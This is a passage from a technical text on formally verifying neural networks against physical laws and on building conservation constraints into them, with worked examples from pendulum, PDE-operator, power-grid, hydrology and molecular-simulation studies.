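Bound propagation avoids the separate cases. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range that must contain the result of each operation. Subtracting one interval from another gives an interval that runs from the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second to the highest value of the first minus the lowest of the second. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval.

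| Range of $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| [0.5, 1] | [1, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |

The lower bound of −0.5 in the first row doesn't prove that the output is non-negative, although the output is 0.5 everywhere. To reach −0.5, the first ReLU would need $x = 0$ and the second $x = 1$ at the same time. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units receive the same $x$. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, in which interval arithmetic bounds $x - x$ by [−1, 1] on [0, 1]. Splitting the network's input range in half proves the property, because the lower bound is 0 on both halves and together they cover every input.

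Methods like this either prove a property or return no answer. They may return no answer because the model violates the property or because the bound is too loose, so a failure to prove the property does not show that the model violates it.

Splitting can require an impractical number of pieces. In this example, a piece of width $s$ gives the bounds $[0.5 - s,\ 0.5 + s]$, so proving that the output is at least 0.49 takes 100 pieces. Cutting each of ten inputs that finely would take $100^{10}$ pieces. No finite number of pieces can prove that the output is at least 0.5, even though it is. Conservation laws present the same difficulty because they are equalities. Interval splitting can usually show only that the residual stays within some tolerance, unless the designer has built the equality into the model.

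CROWN, a widely used refinement, bounds each quantity by linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. On [0, 1] both ReLUs in the example pass their inputs through, so CROWN subtracts $x$ from $x + 0.5$ and gets exactly 0.5 without any splitting. A ReLU whose input can have either sign is harder to bound tightly. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies between the lines $0$ and $(z+1)/2$, and the gap between them loosens later bounds. Newer versions adjust the slope of the lower line, or split at $z = 0$ and bound each side separately. Given enough time for splitting, these versions settle every case for a ReLU network, as an exact solver does.

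### What the pendulum proofs found

Qin and colleagues used a bounding method that can handle the squared velocity in the energy. With $\delta = 0.02$, it proved the property for 70.00 per cent of the boxes. They also ran the network on a fine grid of about 239,000 points and found no violation in 73.98 per cent of the boxes. This grid, which they call exhaustive, can miss violations between its points, but every violation it finds is real. The true share of boxes that satisfy the property therefore lies between the two figures, and about a quarter of the boxes contain a violation. The bounding method was about ten times faster than the grid.

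They then compared two networks with similar test errors. Network A's training included a penalty for breaking the energy rule, while network B's training only minimised prediction error. With $\delta = 0.06$, the proof succeeded on 64.16 per cent of the boxes for A and 34.53 per cent for B. When each network ran for 200 steps on its own outputs, A followed the simulator and came to rest hanging straight down, as a real pendulum would, but B kept swinging.

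The proofs thus picked up a difference that the test error had missed, although simply measuring the residual at the test points might have revealed it too. (One of the published figures looks wrong. The paper gives a gap of 22 percentage points between the proofs and the grid at $\delta = 0.06$. Added to A's 64 per cent, this would mean that 86 per cent of the larger boxes had no violation on the grid, against 74 per cent of the smaller boxes inside them.)

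### Ten small neural operators

A neural operator is a network that takes in a whole field, such as the concentration of a chemical along a pipe, and returns another. Fourier neural operators break the field into waves, rescale some of them by learned amounts and add them up again. On a fixed grid, these steps amount to multiplying by one fixed matrix, as Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) point out in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, so an exact solver can handle such a network like any other.

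They trained ten operators with 85 to 117 parameters to predict the concentration of a chemical that drifts around a ring, spreads out and decays. The input set consisted of all fields on 8, 16 or 32 grid points with concentrations between 0 and 5 and limited jumps between neighbours. They checked two properties with the solver Z3:

- The average concentration, which stands for the mass, must not rise by more than 0.05.
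- No predicted concentration may be negative if every input concentration is at least 0.1.

| | Models | Mass rule: violated | Positivity: proved | Positivity: violated | Positivity: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no ReLUs | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| One ReLU layer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

All ten models broke the mass rule, with violations of 0.12 to 0.64 in Z3's counterexamples. Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tried 5,000 random inputs per model and a gradient search with ten starting points. Z3 found the largest mass violation for seven of the ten models. Its violations were up to 1.6 times as large as those from the gradient search and 2.5 times as large as those from random inputs.

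For positivity in the ReLU models, the search, which takes little compute, did better than Z3. It found negative predictions in all four models, including the three for which Z3 ran out of time. The hand calculation had failed to prove a property that was true, whereas the property Z3 left undecided was false in all three models. It makes sense to run the search first and use the solver only when the search finds no violation.

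These toy operators kept random weights in their hidden layers, and training fitted only the last layer to 500 examples, so their violations are weak evidence about well-trained surrogates. Both proofs are for linear models, which have no ReLU cases to split. A production model could need a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which is far too large for this encoding.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tried a shortcut on eight larger models. They replaced the Fourier part with its value for one reference input. This made the problem much simpler, and Z3 proved positivity for all eight within 2.2 seconds. But those proofs apply to the simplified models. When the researchers used the original models to recheck four mass violations found with the shortcut, one fell below the tolerance.

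### Changes between the grid points

A proof on a grid covers the values at the grid points, while the physical field also has values in between. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give an example with eight grid points on the interval from 0 to 1. They add the ripple

$$r(x) = 0.1\,\big(1 - \cos 16\pi x\big)$$

to the input. It is zero at every grid point, 0.2 halfway between them and 0.1 on average. The operator in their example keeps the average of its input but filters out waves as rapid as this one, so the ripple raises its output by 0.1 everywhere. A verifier that works only with the eight grid values finds no change in the input, so it certifies that the output doesn't change.

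If the deployed program also receives only those eight values, the certificate is correct for the program, but it is still wrong as a claim about how the operator responds to the physical field.

Hsiang and colleagues cover the whole field by carrying bounds on slopes as well as values through each layer. The output can't change between two computed points by more than the largest slope times the distance between them. They also add a guaranteed error bound to every numerical integral. Tighter bounds took much longer to compute. For a one-dimensional test problem, plain intervals took about half a second and gave an output range 56 times as wide as the range found by sampling. CROWN bounds reduced the ratio to 4.9 but took half an hour.

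Their largest model is a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. They proved that its six-hour forecast for 5 p.m. on 15 July 2023 is at most 47.240 °C everywhere in a rectangle around California. The bound is tight, since the highest sampled temperature was 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor.

Any proof for a model this size is impressive, but this one concerns a regional maximum in a single forecast. A model that creates air out of nothing could easily pass the same check. The forecast started from a smooth curve fitted to gridded weather records, and the certificate applies to that curve. Hsiang and colleagues didn't bound the forecast over a range of starting states, because such bounds loosen exponentially with depth and this model has eight layers. They leave conservation laws to future work.

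### Why a small residual need not mean a small error

The same method can bound the residual, which measures how far an output is from satisfying its governing equation. Hsiang and colleagues certify the largest residual at any point in space, but only for one given input. They then ask how wrong the solution itself can be.

The one-dimensional Poisson equation, $-u'' = a$, describes among other things the shape $u$ of a stretched string under a load $a$. Suppose the string has length $L$ and both ends held at zero. If a model's prediction $u_\theta$ has a residual of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere and misses the end values by at most $\delta$, then

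$$\max |u_\theta - u| \le \frac{L^2}{8}\,\varepsilon + \delta.$$

This is because the error $e = u_\theta - u$ satisfies the same equation with the residual as its load. The worst case is a residual of $\varepsilon$ along the whole string and an error of $\delta$ at both ends. The error is then $\delta + \varepsilon x(L - x)/2$, which peaks in the middle at $\delta + \varepsilon L^2/8$. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.008$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the error is at most $0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002$. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing the true solution.

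Other equations amplify the residual much more. The Helmholtz equation, $-u'' - \kappa^2 u = a$, describes vibrations. If the residual is a wave of frequency $\omega$, the error is the residual divided by $\omega^2 - \kappa^2$. When that difference is 0.01, the error is a hundred times the residual, much as small pushes in time with a swing build up a large motion. The certified error bounds reflect this:

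| Equation | Certified residual | Certified error bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.111 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Helmholtz | 0.283 | 18.03 | 0.0007 |

The Helmholtz model was very accurate, but the bound was loose because it has to allow for a residual at the worst possible frequency, and the model's residual evidently contained little of that frequency. The looseness is no reason to distrust the model, but it keeps the bound from being a useful guarantee.

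A prediction can also have a small error but a large residual. If a prediction for the string is off by $0.001 \sin(100\pi x)$, its error never exceeds 0.001, but its residual reaches about 99 because differentiating the sine twice multiplies its amplitude by $(100\pi)^2$. How serious this is depends on whether the user needs the string's shape or its curvature.

Later steps in a calculation can amplify a residual too. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026) study programs that estimate the unmeasured part of a system's state from sensor readings. One network translates the state into coordinates in which estimation errors die away, and a second translates it back. For one oscillator, they proved that the first network's residual is at most 0.000513 over a stated region. But the second network can magnify an error 235.7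 times, and translating there and back can miss by 0.0598, so the eventual error bound is

$$235.7 \times 0.000513 + 0.0598 \approx 0.181.$$

For another oscillator, the residual bound was fifteen times larger, at 0.0077, but the error bound was only 0.112 because the magnification was much smaller.

### Certificates that need only the output

A checker can also bound the error of an output without access to the model that produced it. Dovelos (2026) does this in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* for the impedance, or resistance to the current, when an electrode passes current through heart tissue. The solver has to supply a voltage field with the correct values at the electrode and the ground, which gives a lower bound on the impedance, and a current field that conserves charge exactly, which gives an upper bound.

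Two ordinary resistors show how this works. Resistors of 1 ohm and 3 ohms in series have a true resistance of 4 ohms. With 1 volt across the pair, guessing that half the voltage drops across each gives a power of $0.25/1 + 0.25/3 = 1/3$ watt, which corresponds to 3 ohms. Any wrong guess about the voltages gives too low a resistance. The same resistors in parallel have a true resistance of 0.75 ohms. With 1 ampere through the pair, guessing that the current splits equally gives a power of $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1$ watt, which corresponds to 1 ohm. Any wrong split that conserves charge gives too high a resistance.

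Dovelos first tested the checker on a conventional solver with five planted bugs. Engineers often validate a solver by refining its grid until the answer settles. All five faulty versions passed that test because their answers settled, even though they were wrong. The certificate detected all five, including one whose answer was only 0.2 per cent off.

The results for neural networks depended on what the networks predicted. Some networks output weights for combining a few standard fields that Dovelos had extracted from accurate solutions. Their certified intervals for the impedance were at most 0.0021 per cent wide for inputs within the training range and 0.3 to 25 per cent wide outside it. Every interval contained the true impedance. Statistical intervals calibrated within the training range, and meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, missed it in all 14 tests outside that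 range.

A Fourier neural operator that predicted each grid value separately did far worse. On one test, its median error was 0.36 millivolts in a field of 1 volt, but its certified intervals were over a thousand times as wide as the impedance. As with the rippled string, small errors in the values produced large errors in their slopes. The grid has cells only a nanometre thick near the electrode's corners, and an error of 0.1 millivolts across such a cell creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre.

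This kind of certificate covers one output at a time, so it can't show in advance that a model is safe over a whole set of inputs. But every prediction that someone relies on can come with its own certificate. For the smallest network, a prediction takes about a millisecond and the check takes about a second.

### Worst-case violations in power grids

Power grid operators must choose generator settings that meet demand cheaply and keep voltages and line currents within limits. Giraud and colleagues trained neural networks to do this for grids with 57 to 793 connection points, known as buses. In their input set, every load can vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value.

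A program searches for the smallest provable bound on how much the model violates the constraint. It proposes a threshold, and a verifier from the CROWN family tries to prove that no input produces a larger violation. Each success lowers the bound, and a time-out leaves it unchanged. The worst violation cannot exceed the final bound, but it may be far smaller.

They also added CROWN bounds to the training objective, so that training directly reduced the upper bound. The table gives the voltage violations, as fractions of the nominal voltage, for the network that predicts every voltage in the 793-bus grid.

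| Training | Largest violation in 5,000 test cases | Certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| With bounds in the objective | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The figures 53.0 and 0.35 are upper bounds on the worst-case voltage violation, although Giraud and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in the violation itself. The true worst case lies between 0.01 and 53.0 for the first network and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the second, so the second could be slightly worse. Part of the improvement may come from the second network being easier to bound. The reduction is still valuable because an operator can plan better around an upper bound of 0.35 than one of 53.0, although Giraud and colleagues accept that 0.35 may be too high for widespread use. They had a better result on the 57-bus grid, where they proved that the retrained network does not exceed a line limit for any demand in the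 set.

### Where a proof stops

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The power-grid certificates cover limits on generators, voltages and lines, but not the balance between supply and demand at each bus, which is also a physical requirement. On the 793-bus grid, adding bounds to the training objective improved every certified ceiling but lowered the average match between predicted and required active power at individual loads from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent. Albarghouthi notes that some verification researchers, himself included, think specifying the right properties is harder than proving them.

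A certificate also covers only the stated set of inputs, and a smaller set makes it look better. Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of demands step by step, and for the networks that predict generator settings, nearly all the upper bounds fell close to zero. At the last step, every load was fixed at 80 per cent of its nominal value, so the set contained a single input.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common single-precision format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. If a reservoir model stores 100 million kilograms of water and adds 3 kilograms, it still has 100 million, even if a proof over the real numbers shows that it conserves mass. Albarghouthi cites work showing that networks verified over the real numbers may fail the same property under rounded arithmetic. The certificates of Baheri and Laguna Peralta are for real numbers, and Hsiang and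 colleagues also leave rounding in the network's arithmetic to future work. Dovelos includes rounding in the bounds.

The properties in this section relate inputs to outputs, so proving them doesn't show how the network reaches its answers, even when the solver has used every weight. A proof that a pendulum's predicted energy never increases could hold even for a network like Liao and Cao's, whose predictions showed no sign of using the energy.

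## Building the constraint into the model

Proving that a finished network obeys a law is hard partly because nothing in the network's design makes it obey. A designer who knows the law beforehand can build it in as a soft or hard constraint. A soft constraint adds a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimises, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the law. A hard constraint does guarantee this, because it changes the architecture so that the network can't produce a violating output, whatever its weights.

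### Why a penalty leaves violations

Suppose a model's two outputs must add up to 6, but measurement errors have left a training example that reads (3, 4). Training with a penalty then minimises

$$(y_1 - 3)^2 + (y_2 - 4)^2 + \lambda\,(y_1 + y_2 - 6)^2,$$

where the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$. At the minimum, the residual is $1/(1 + 2\lambda)$. That is 0.33 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.05 for $\lambda = 10$, and no finite weight brings it to zero. With error-free data, a perfect fit would have no residual, but real networks don't fit perfectly. The penalty also acts only at the inputs where training computes it.

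Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, show that a penalty can have little effect at inputs not used in training. They trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 to learn a function whose values had to stay out of certain regions, then tested them between −2 and 2.

| Network | Mean squared error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.85 | 3.16 |
| With a penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 |
| With a hard constraint | 0.16 | 0.00 |

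The penalty made both figures worse. This comparison favours the hard constraint, which applied the known limits over the whole test range. A penalty needs no labelled data, so it could have been computed across the same range, which would probably have narrowed the gap. In another experiment, on steering a vehicle around two obstacles, a penalty cut the largest violation from 158 to 7. The hard constraint cut it to zero, but the resulting routes had a cost about 8 per cent higher than those with the penalty.

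### Computing one output from the others

The earlier example of the three water tanks used the simplest hard constraint, in which one network subtracts its predictions for two tanks from the total to get the third. One line of algebra proves that the network conserves mass for every input, so verifying it doesn't require a solver.

Building in the constraint guarantees the correct sum, but it can make the output less accurate. Suppose a network's raw output is (3, 4), the two numbers must add up to 6, and the true values are (1, 5). The raw output has a squared error of $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. If the designer keeps the first number and computes the second from the sum, the result is (3, 3) and the squared error rises to 8. If the designer instead keeps the second number and computes the first, the result is (2, 4) and the squared error falls to 2.

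*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration of this construction on a large problem. Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to show individual clouds, so they need a separate rule for how rising air moves heat and water within each column. Beucler and colleagues trained networks on 42 million examples to replace a slow simulation of this process. An ordinary network trained for this task doesn't quite conserve energy, and over a long climate projection the energy it creates can exceed the warming effect of greenhouse gases.

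The networks had 304 inputs and just over 200 outputs. The outputs had to satisfy four laws: conservation of energy, of water, and of two kinds of radiation. The constrained network predicted all but four of the outputs. Four fixed layers then computed the rest, one law at a time. For example, one layer set the humidity change at the lowest level to whatever balanced the water budget. These layers were in place during training, so the network could adjust its other outputs to them.

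The constrained network had a mean squared error within 3 per cent of the best unconstrained network's and satisfied the four laws to about a billionth of a per cent. In networks with a penalty for breaking the laws, a larger weight on the laws always increased the prediction error.

The errors were largest at whichever level the fixed layers computed, as expected, since that output absorbs the errors of all the other outputs in its equation. Counting errors at that level more heavily in training removed the effect. Beucler and colleagues also caution that obeying the laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate.

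Sometimes no output can be computed from the others at every input. In an example from Min and Azizan, the outputs must satisfy $x\,y_1 + (x - 1)\,y_2 = 1$. At $x = 0$ the $y_1$ term vanishes, so the equation can't be solved for $y_1$, and at $x = 1$ the same happens with $y_2$.

### Projecting the output onto the constraint

Projection treats all the outputs alike. It replaces the raw output $\hat y$ with the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. If the constraint is $Ay = b$, where $A$ is a matrix with one row per equation, that point is

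$$y = \hat y - A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1} (A\hat y - b).$$

The last bracket is the residual, and the factors in front of it spread the correction over the outputs. Multiplying both sides by $A$ gives $Ay = A\hat y - (A\hat y - b) = b$, so the result always satisfies the constraint. (The formula requires that no equation repeats or contradicts the others.)

For $y_1 + y_2 = 6$, $A$ is the row (1, 1) and $AA^\top$ is 2. The raw output (3, 4) has a residual of 1, so the formula subtracts half of that from each number and returns (2.5, 3.5).

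| | Output | Sum | Errors if the truth is (1, 5) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (3, 4) | 7 | 2, −1 | 5 |
| Second computed from first | (3, 3) | 6 | 2, −2 | 8 |
| First computed from second | (2, 4) | 6 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| Projected | (2.5, 3.5) | 6 | 1.5, −1.5 | 4.5 |

The projected output obeys the law and is slightly closer to the truth, but it is still wrong. In every row that obeys the law, the two errors cancel. The residual is zero whenever they cancel, however large they are.

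Projection can't increase the squared error when the truth satisfies the constraint, and the reason is Pythagoras' theorem. The allowed outputs form a line (in higher dimensions, a flat surface). The projection moves the raw output to that line at a right angle, and the truth lies somewhere on the line. The raw output, the projected output and the truth therefore form a right-angled triangle:

$$\|\hat y - y_{\text{true}}\|^2 = \|\hat y - y\|^2 + \|y - y_{\text{true}}\|^2.$$

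In the example this is $5 = 0.5 + 4.5$. The raw output's error is the longest side and the projected output's error is one of the shorter sides, so projection can't increase the error.

The guarantee applies to the total squared error, not to each output. Here the error in the second number grew from 1 to 1.5. The guarantee also depends on the units, because measuring one output in grams instead of kilograms changes which point is nearest. It fails if the truth, or the record that stands in for it, breaks the constraint. If the recorded values are (3, 4), projecting a perfect prediction raises its squared error from 0 to 0.5. Mattheakis, Protopapas and colleagues (2019) saw this in *Physical Symmetries Embedded in Neural Networks* with a network that could only produce functions symmetric about zero. When they shifted the data so that the symmetry no longer held, its test error rose above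 an ordinary network's.

### Inequalities and derivatives

Projecting a model's output onto one law can make it violate another. If the two numbers are masses and the raw output is (0.2, 6.8), the projected output is (−0.3, 6.3), which has the right total but a negative mass.

HardNet extends the formula to inequalities. It leaves an output unchanged if it is within the limits and otherwise moves it to the limit it has crossed. With several constraints, it moves the output in a direction that doesn't disturb those already satisfied. The result is then not always the nearest allowed point, so the argument from Pythagoras no longer holds and the error can grow. Min and Azizan also proved that if the plain networks can approximate any continuous function, the constrained ones can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will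 find such an approximation.

Their formula can handle at most as many constrained quantities as the model has outputs. A model of three tanks has three outputs but four constrained quantities (the total mass and the mass in each tank), so the formula can't enforce conservation and non-negativity together. A simpler design enforces both by having the network predict three non-negative shares that add up to one and multiply each by the total mass.

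Later work applies projection to harder constraints. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) covers equations that contain derivatives, where finding the nearest allowed output means solving an optimisation problem that takes a lot of computation. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses projection to keep totals over a whole region constant. *Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations* (2026) applies HardNet's rule for a single inequality to a model of how complex fluids flow, so that the model's output can't violate a thermodynamic limit.

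### Rivers and imperfect rain gauges

Hydrologists often predict a river's flow from rainfall with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one day to the next. *MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced a variant whose memory cells represent stored water. Each day the network divides the rain among the cells, moves water between them and releases some, always in shares that add up to one. Some of the released water must evaporate or sink into deep ground, usually in unrecorded amounts, so the network sends it to a hidden sink. In practice, the constraint therefore prevents the model from creating water but doesn't limit how much it discards.

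This makes under-recorded rain a problem. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls on a river basin, 10 mm evaporates and 90 mm reaches the river, but the gauges record only 80 mm. Over the long run, a strictly conserving model can't predict more than 80 mm of flow, however much data it learns from, while an ordinary LSTM can learn to compensate for the missing rain.

In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy models lose when they must strictly conserve mass, using data from 530 American basins. Ordinary LSTMs predict flow better than conventional hydrological models, and one proposed reason was that conventional models conserve mass even when the measurements don't. They used two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, with different rainfall totals. They scored the models by Nash–Sutcliffe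 efficiency (NSE), on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow, and by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the observed flow.

| Model | Median NSE, Daymet | Median NSE, NLDAS | Mutual information, Daymet | Mutual information, NLDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
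| Conventional model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that strict conservation does some harm but explains only a small fraction of the conventional model's disadvantage. The NSE figures support this, since conservation accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap with Daymet. But it accounts for 0.03 of the 0.07 gap in mutual information, which isn't a small fraction. Under-recorded rain can't fully explain the harm, because Daymet probably overstates the rainfall, yet the constraint reduced performance slightly more with Daymet than with NLDAS.

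Elsewhere the constraint helps. In basins that people have heavily altered, *Assessing the Hydrologic Suitability of MC-LSTM for Reliable Streamflow Prediction* (Sahu and Sharma, 2026) reports a median NSE of 0.69 for the mass-conserving network and 0.62 for the ordinary one.

### A model that conserves water and misplaces the snow

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, studied what happens to the water inside such a network. They built strict and relaxed versions of a network that tracks water on a grid over a snowy basin in Colorado. The relaxed version can add or remove water. At the basin's outlet, the strict version had an NSE of 0.76 and the relaxed one 0.81.

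In the real basin, winter snow stays on the mountains and melts in late spring. The network instead removed much of that water during the winter. The flow into its sink, which is meant to represent losses such as evaporation, varied with precipitation but hardly with a conventional model's estimate of evaporation. The network therefore conserved water and predicted the river's flow well, but simulated the snow incorrectly. Wang and colleagues found this by comparing its internal stores with independent records of snow and soil moisture.

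The training set-up probably contributed. For each prediction, the strict version received only the last 60 days of weather and started with empty stores, so snow that fell in January could not add to the flow in June. The relaxed version received 180 days, so its better score may not come from the relaxation alone.

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of concern into 37 tests of whether hydrological models conserve mass, energy and momentum and respond sensibly to changes. The paper checked the tests on deliberately faulty models. One of these computes the water in storage as whatever balances the budget. Its budget always closes, but the storage leaves its physical range, so the model failed in all 20 trials. Another loses 15 per cent of its water and still has an NSE of 0.93, against 0.97 for a version that conserves it.

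They then tested 32 models, including five versions of a mass-conserving network. All five versions failed at least one test. Across the 32 models, the failures concerned responses to changes and limits on storage, not the long-term water budget.

### Forces that come from an energy

For molecular simulations, the constraint costs computing time instead of accuracy. The network can predict the potential energy $V$ of a set of atoms and derive the force on each atom from it,

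$$\mathbf{f}_j = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial \mathbf{r}_j},$$

where $\mathbf{r}_j$ is the position of atom $j$. These forces conserve energy automatically. If the atoms move around and return to where they started, $V$ has its old value again, so the forces have done no net work. Predicting the forces directly avoids the derivative, which makes a prediction two to three times as slow, but it also removes the guarantee.

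A small error in the force is enough to break conservation of energy. Suppose a force on a particle points along $x$ and has strength $0.01y$. If the particle moves around a square with sides of length 1, the force does no work along three sides and 0.01 units along the fourth, where $y = 1$. The particle gains 0.01 units of energy on every lap in one direction, so no potential energy can produce this force.

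*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) compared the two designs on liquid water. The direct network had a somewhat larger average force error, 24.8 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström against 19.4 for the network that derived its forces. Its forces were also nearly conservative, scoring only 0.004 on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 1 (no conservative part). But in a simulation that should have kept its energy constant, the direct network's water heated up by about 7 degrees per trillionth of a second, fast enough to take water from room temperature past its boiling point within about ten trillionths of a second.

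Chemists can control the temperature with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities, but here thermostats hid the fault without removing it. A thermostat acting on the total kinetic energy held the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of its target, but the oxygen atoms were about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold. A thermostat acting strongly on each atom kept both elements close to the target, but it slowed the molecules' diffusion about fivefold.

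According to *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025), direct-force models led several of the field's main benchmarks even though their energy drifted significantly in simulations. To reduce this drift, the paper first trains a network on direct forces, which is faster, and then fine-tunes it to derive forces from an energy. Bigi and colleagues also propose a network that can produce both direct and derived forces. The simulation uses direct forces for most steps and corrects them with derived forces every eighth step. This took about 20 per cent longer than using direct forces alone, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation.

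However, such a model conserves the energy it predicts, which may differ from the real energy. A network that made every chemical bond twice as stiff as it really is would conserve energy just as well, but its molecules would vibrate about 40 per cent too fast.

### What remains to explain

A hard constraint makes the model satisfy the one relation that the designer supplied, for every input, up to rounding error. Attribution adds nothing to this check, because the residual is zero everywhere and its integrated gradients and Shapley values are therefore zero too. Reading the final layer's formula is enough to confirm that the relation holds, and running a few inputs will catch most programming mistakes.

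The rest of the model is as opaque as before. For two outputs that must add up to 6, projection gives

$$y_1 = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2), \qquad y_2 = 3 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2).$$

The constraint fixes the sum, and the network alone determines the difference. In the example, the network's difference is −1 and the true difference is −4, so all the remaining error is in the difference. An attribution may help an engineer find which inputs the network uses to set it.

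It is better to explain the difference $y_1 - y_2$ than either output. Suppose the required total is itself an input, $T$, so that $T/2$ replaces the 3 in both formulas. With a baseline of zero, a total of 6 then gets 3 units of credit for $y_1$ from the final layer alone, even if the rest of the network doesn't use $T$. The $T/2$ terms cancel in the difference, so its attribution describes only what the network learned.

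An engineer could use the relaxed version of the Colorado model to estimate how much each earlier day's snowfall contributed to the predicted June flow. A clear contribution from January would show that winter snow affects the prediction, but not that the model stored the water until spring. To check that, the engineer would still need to compare the model with the snow records.
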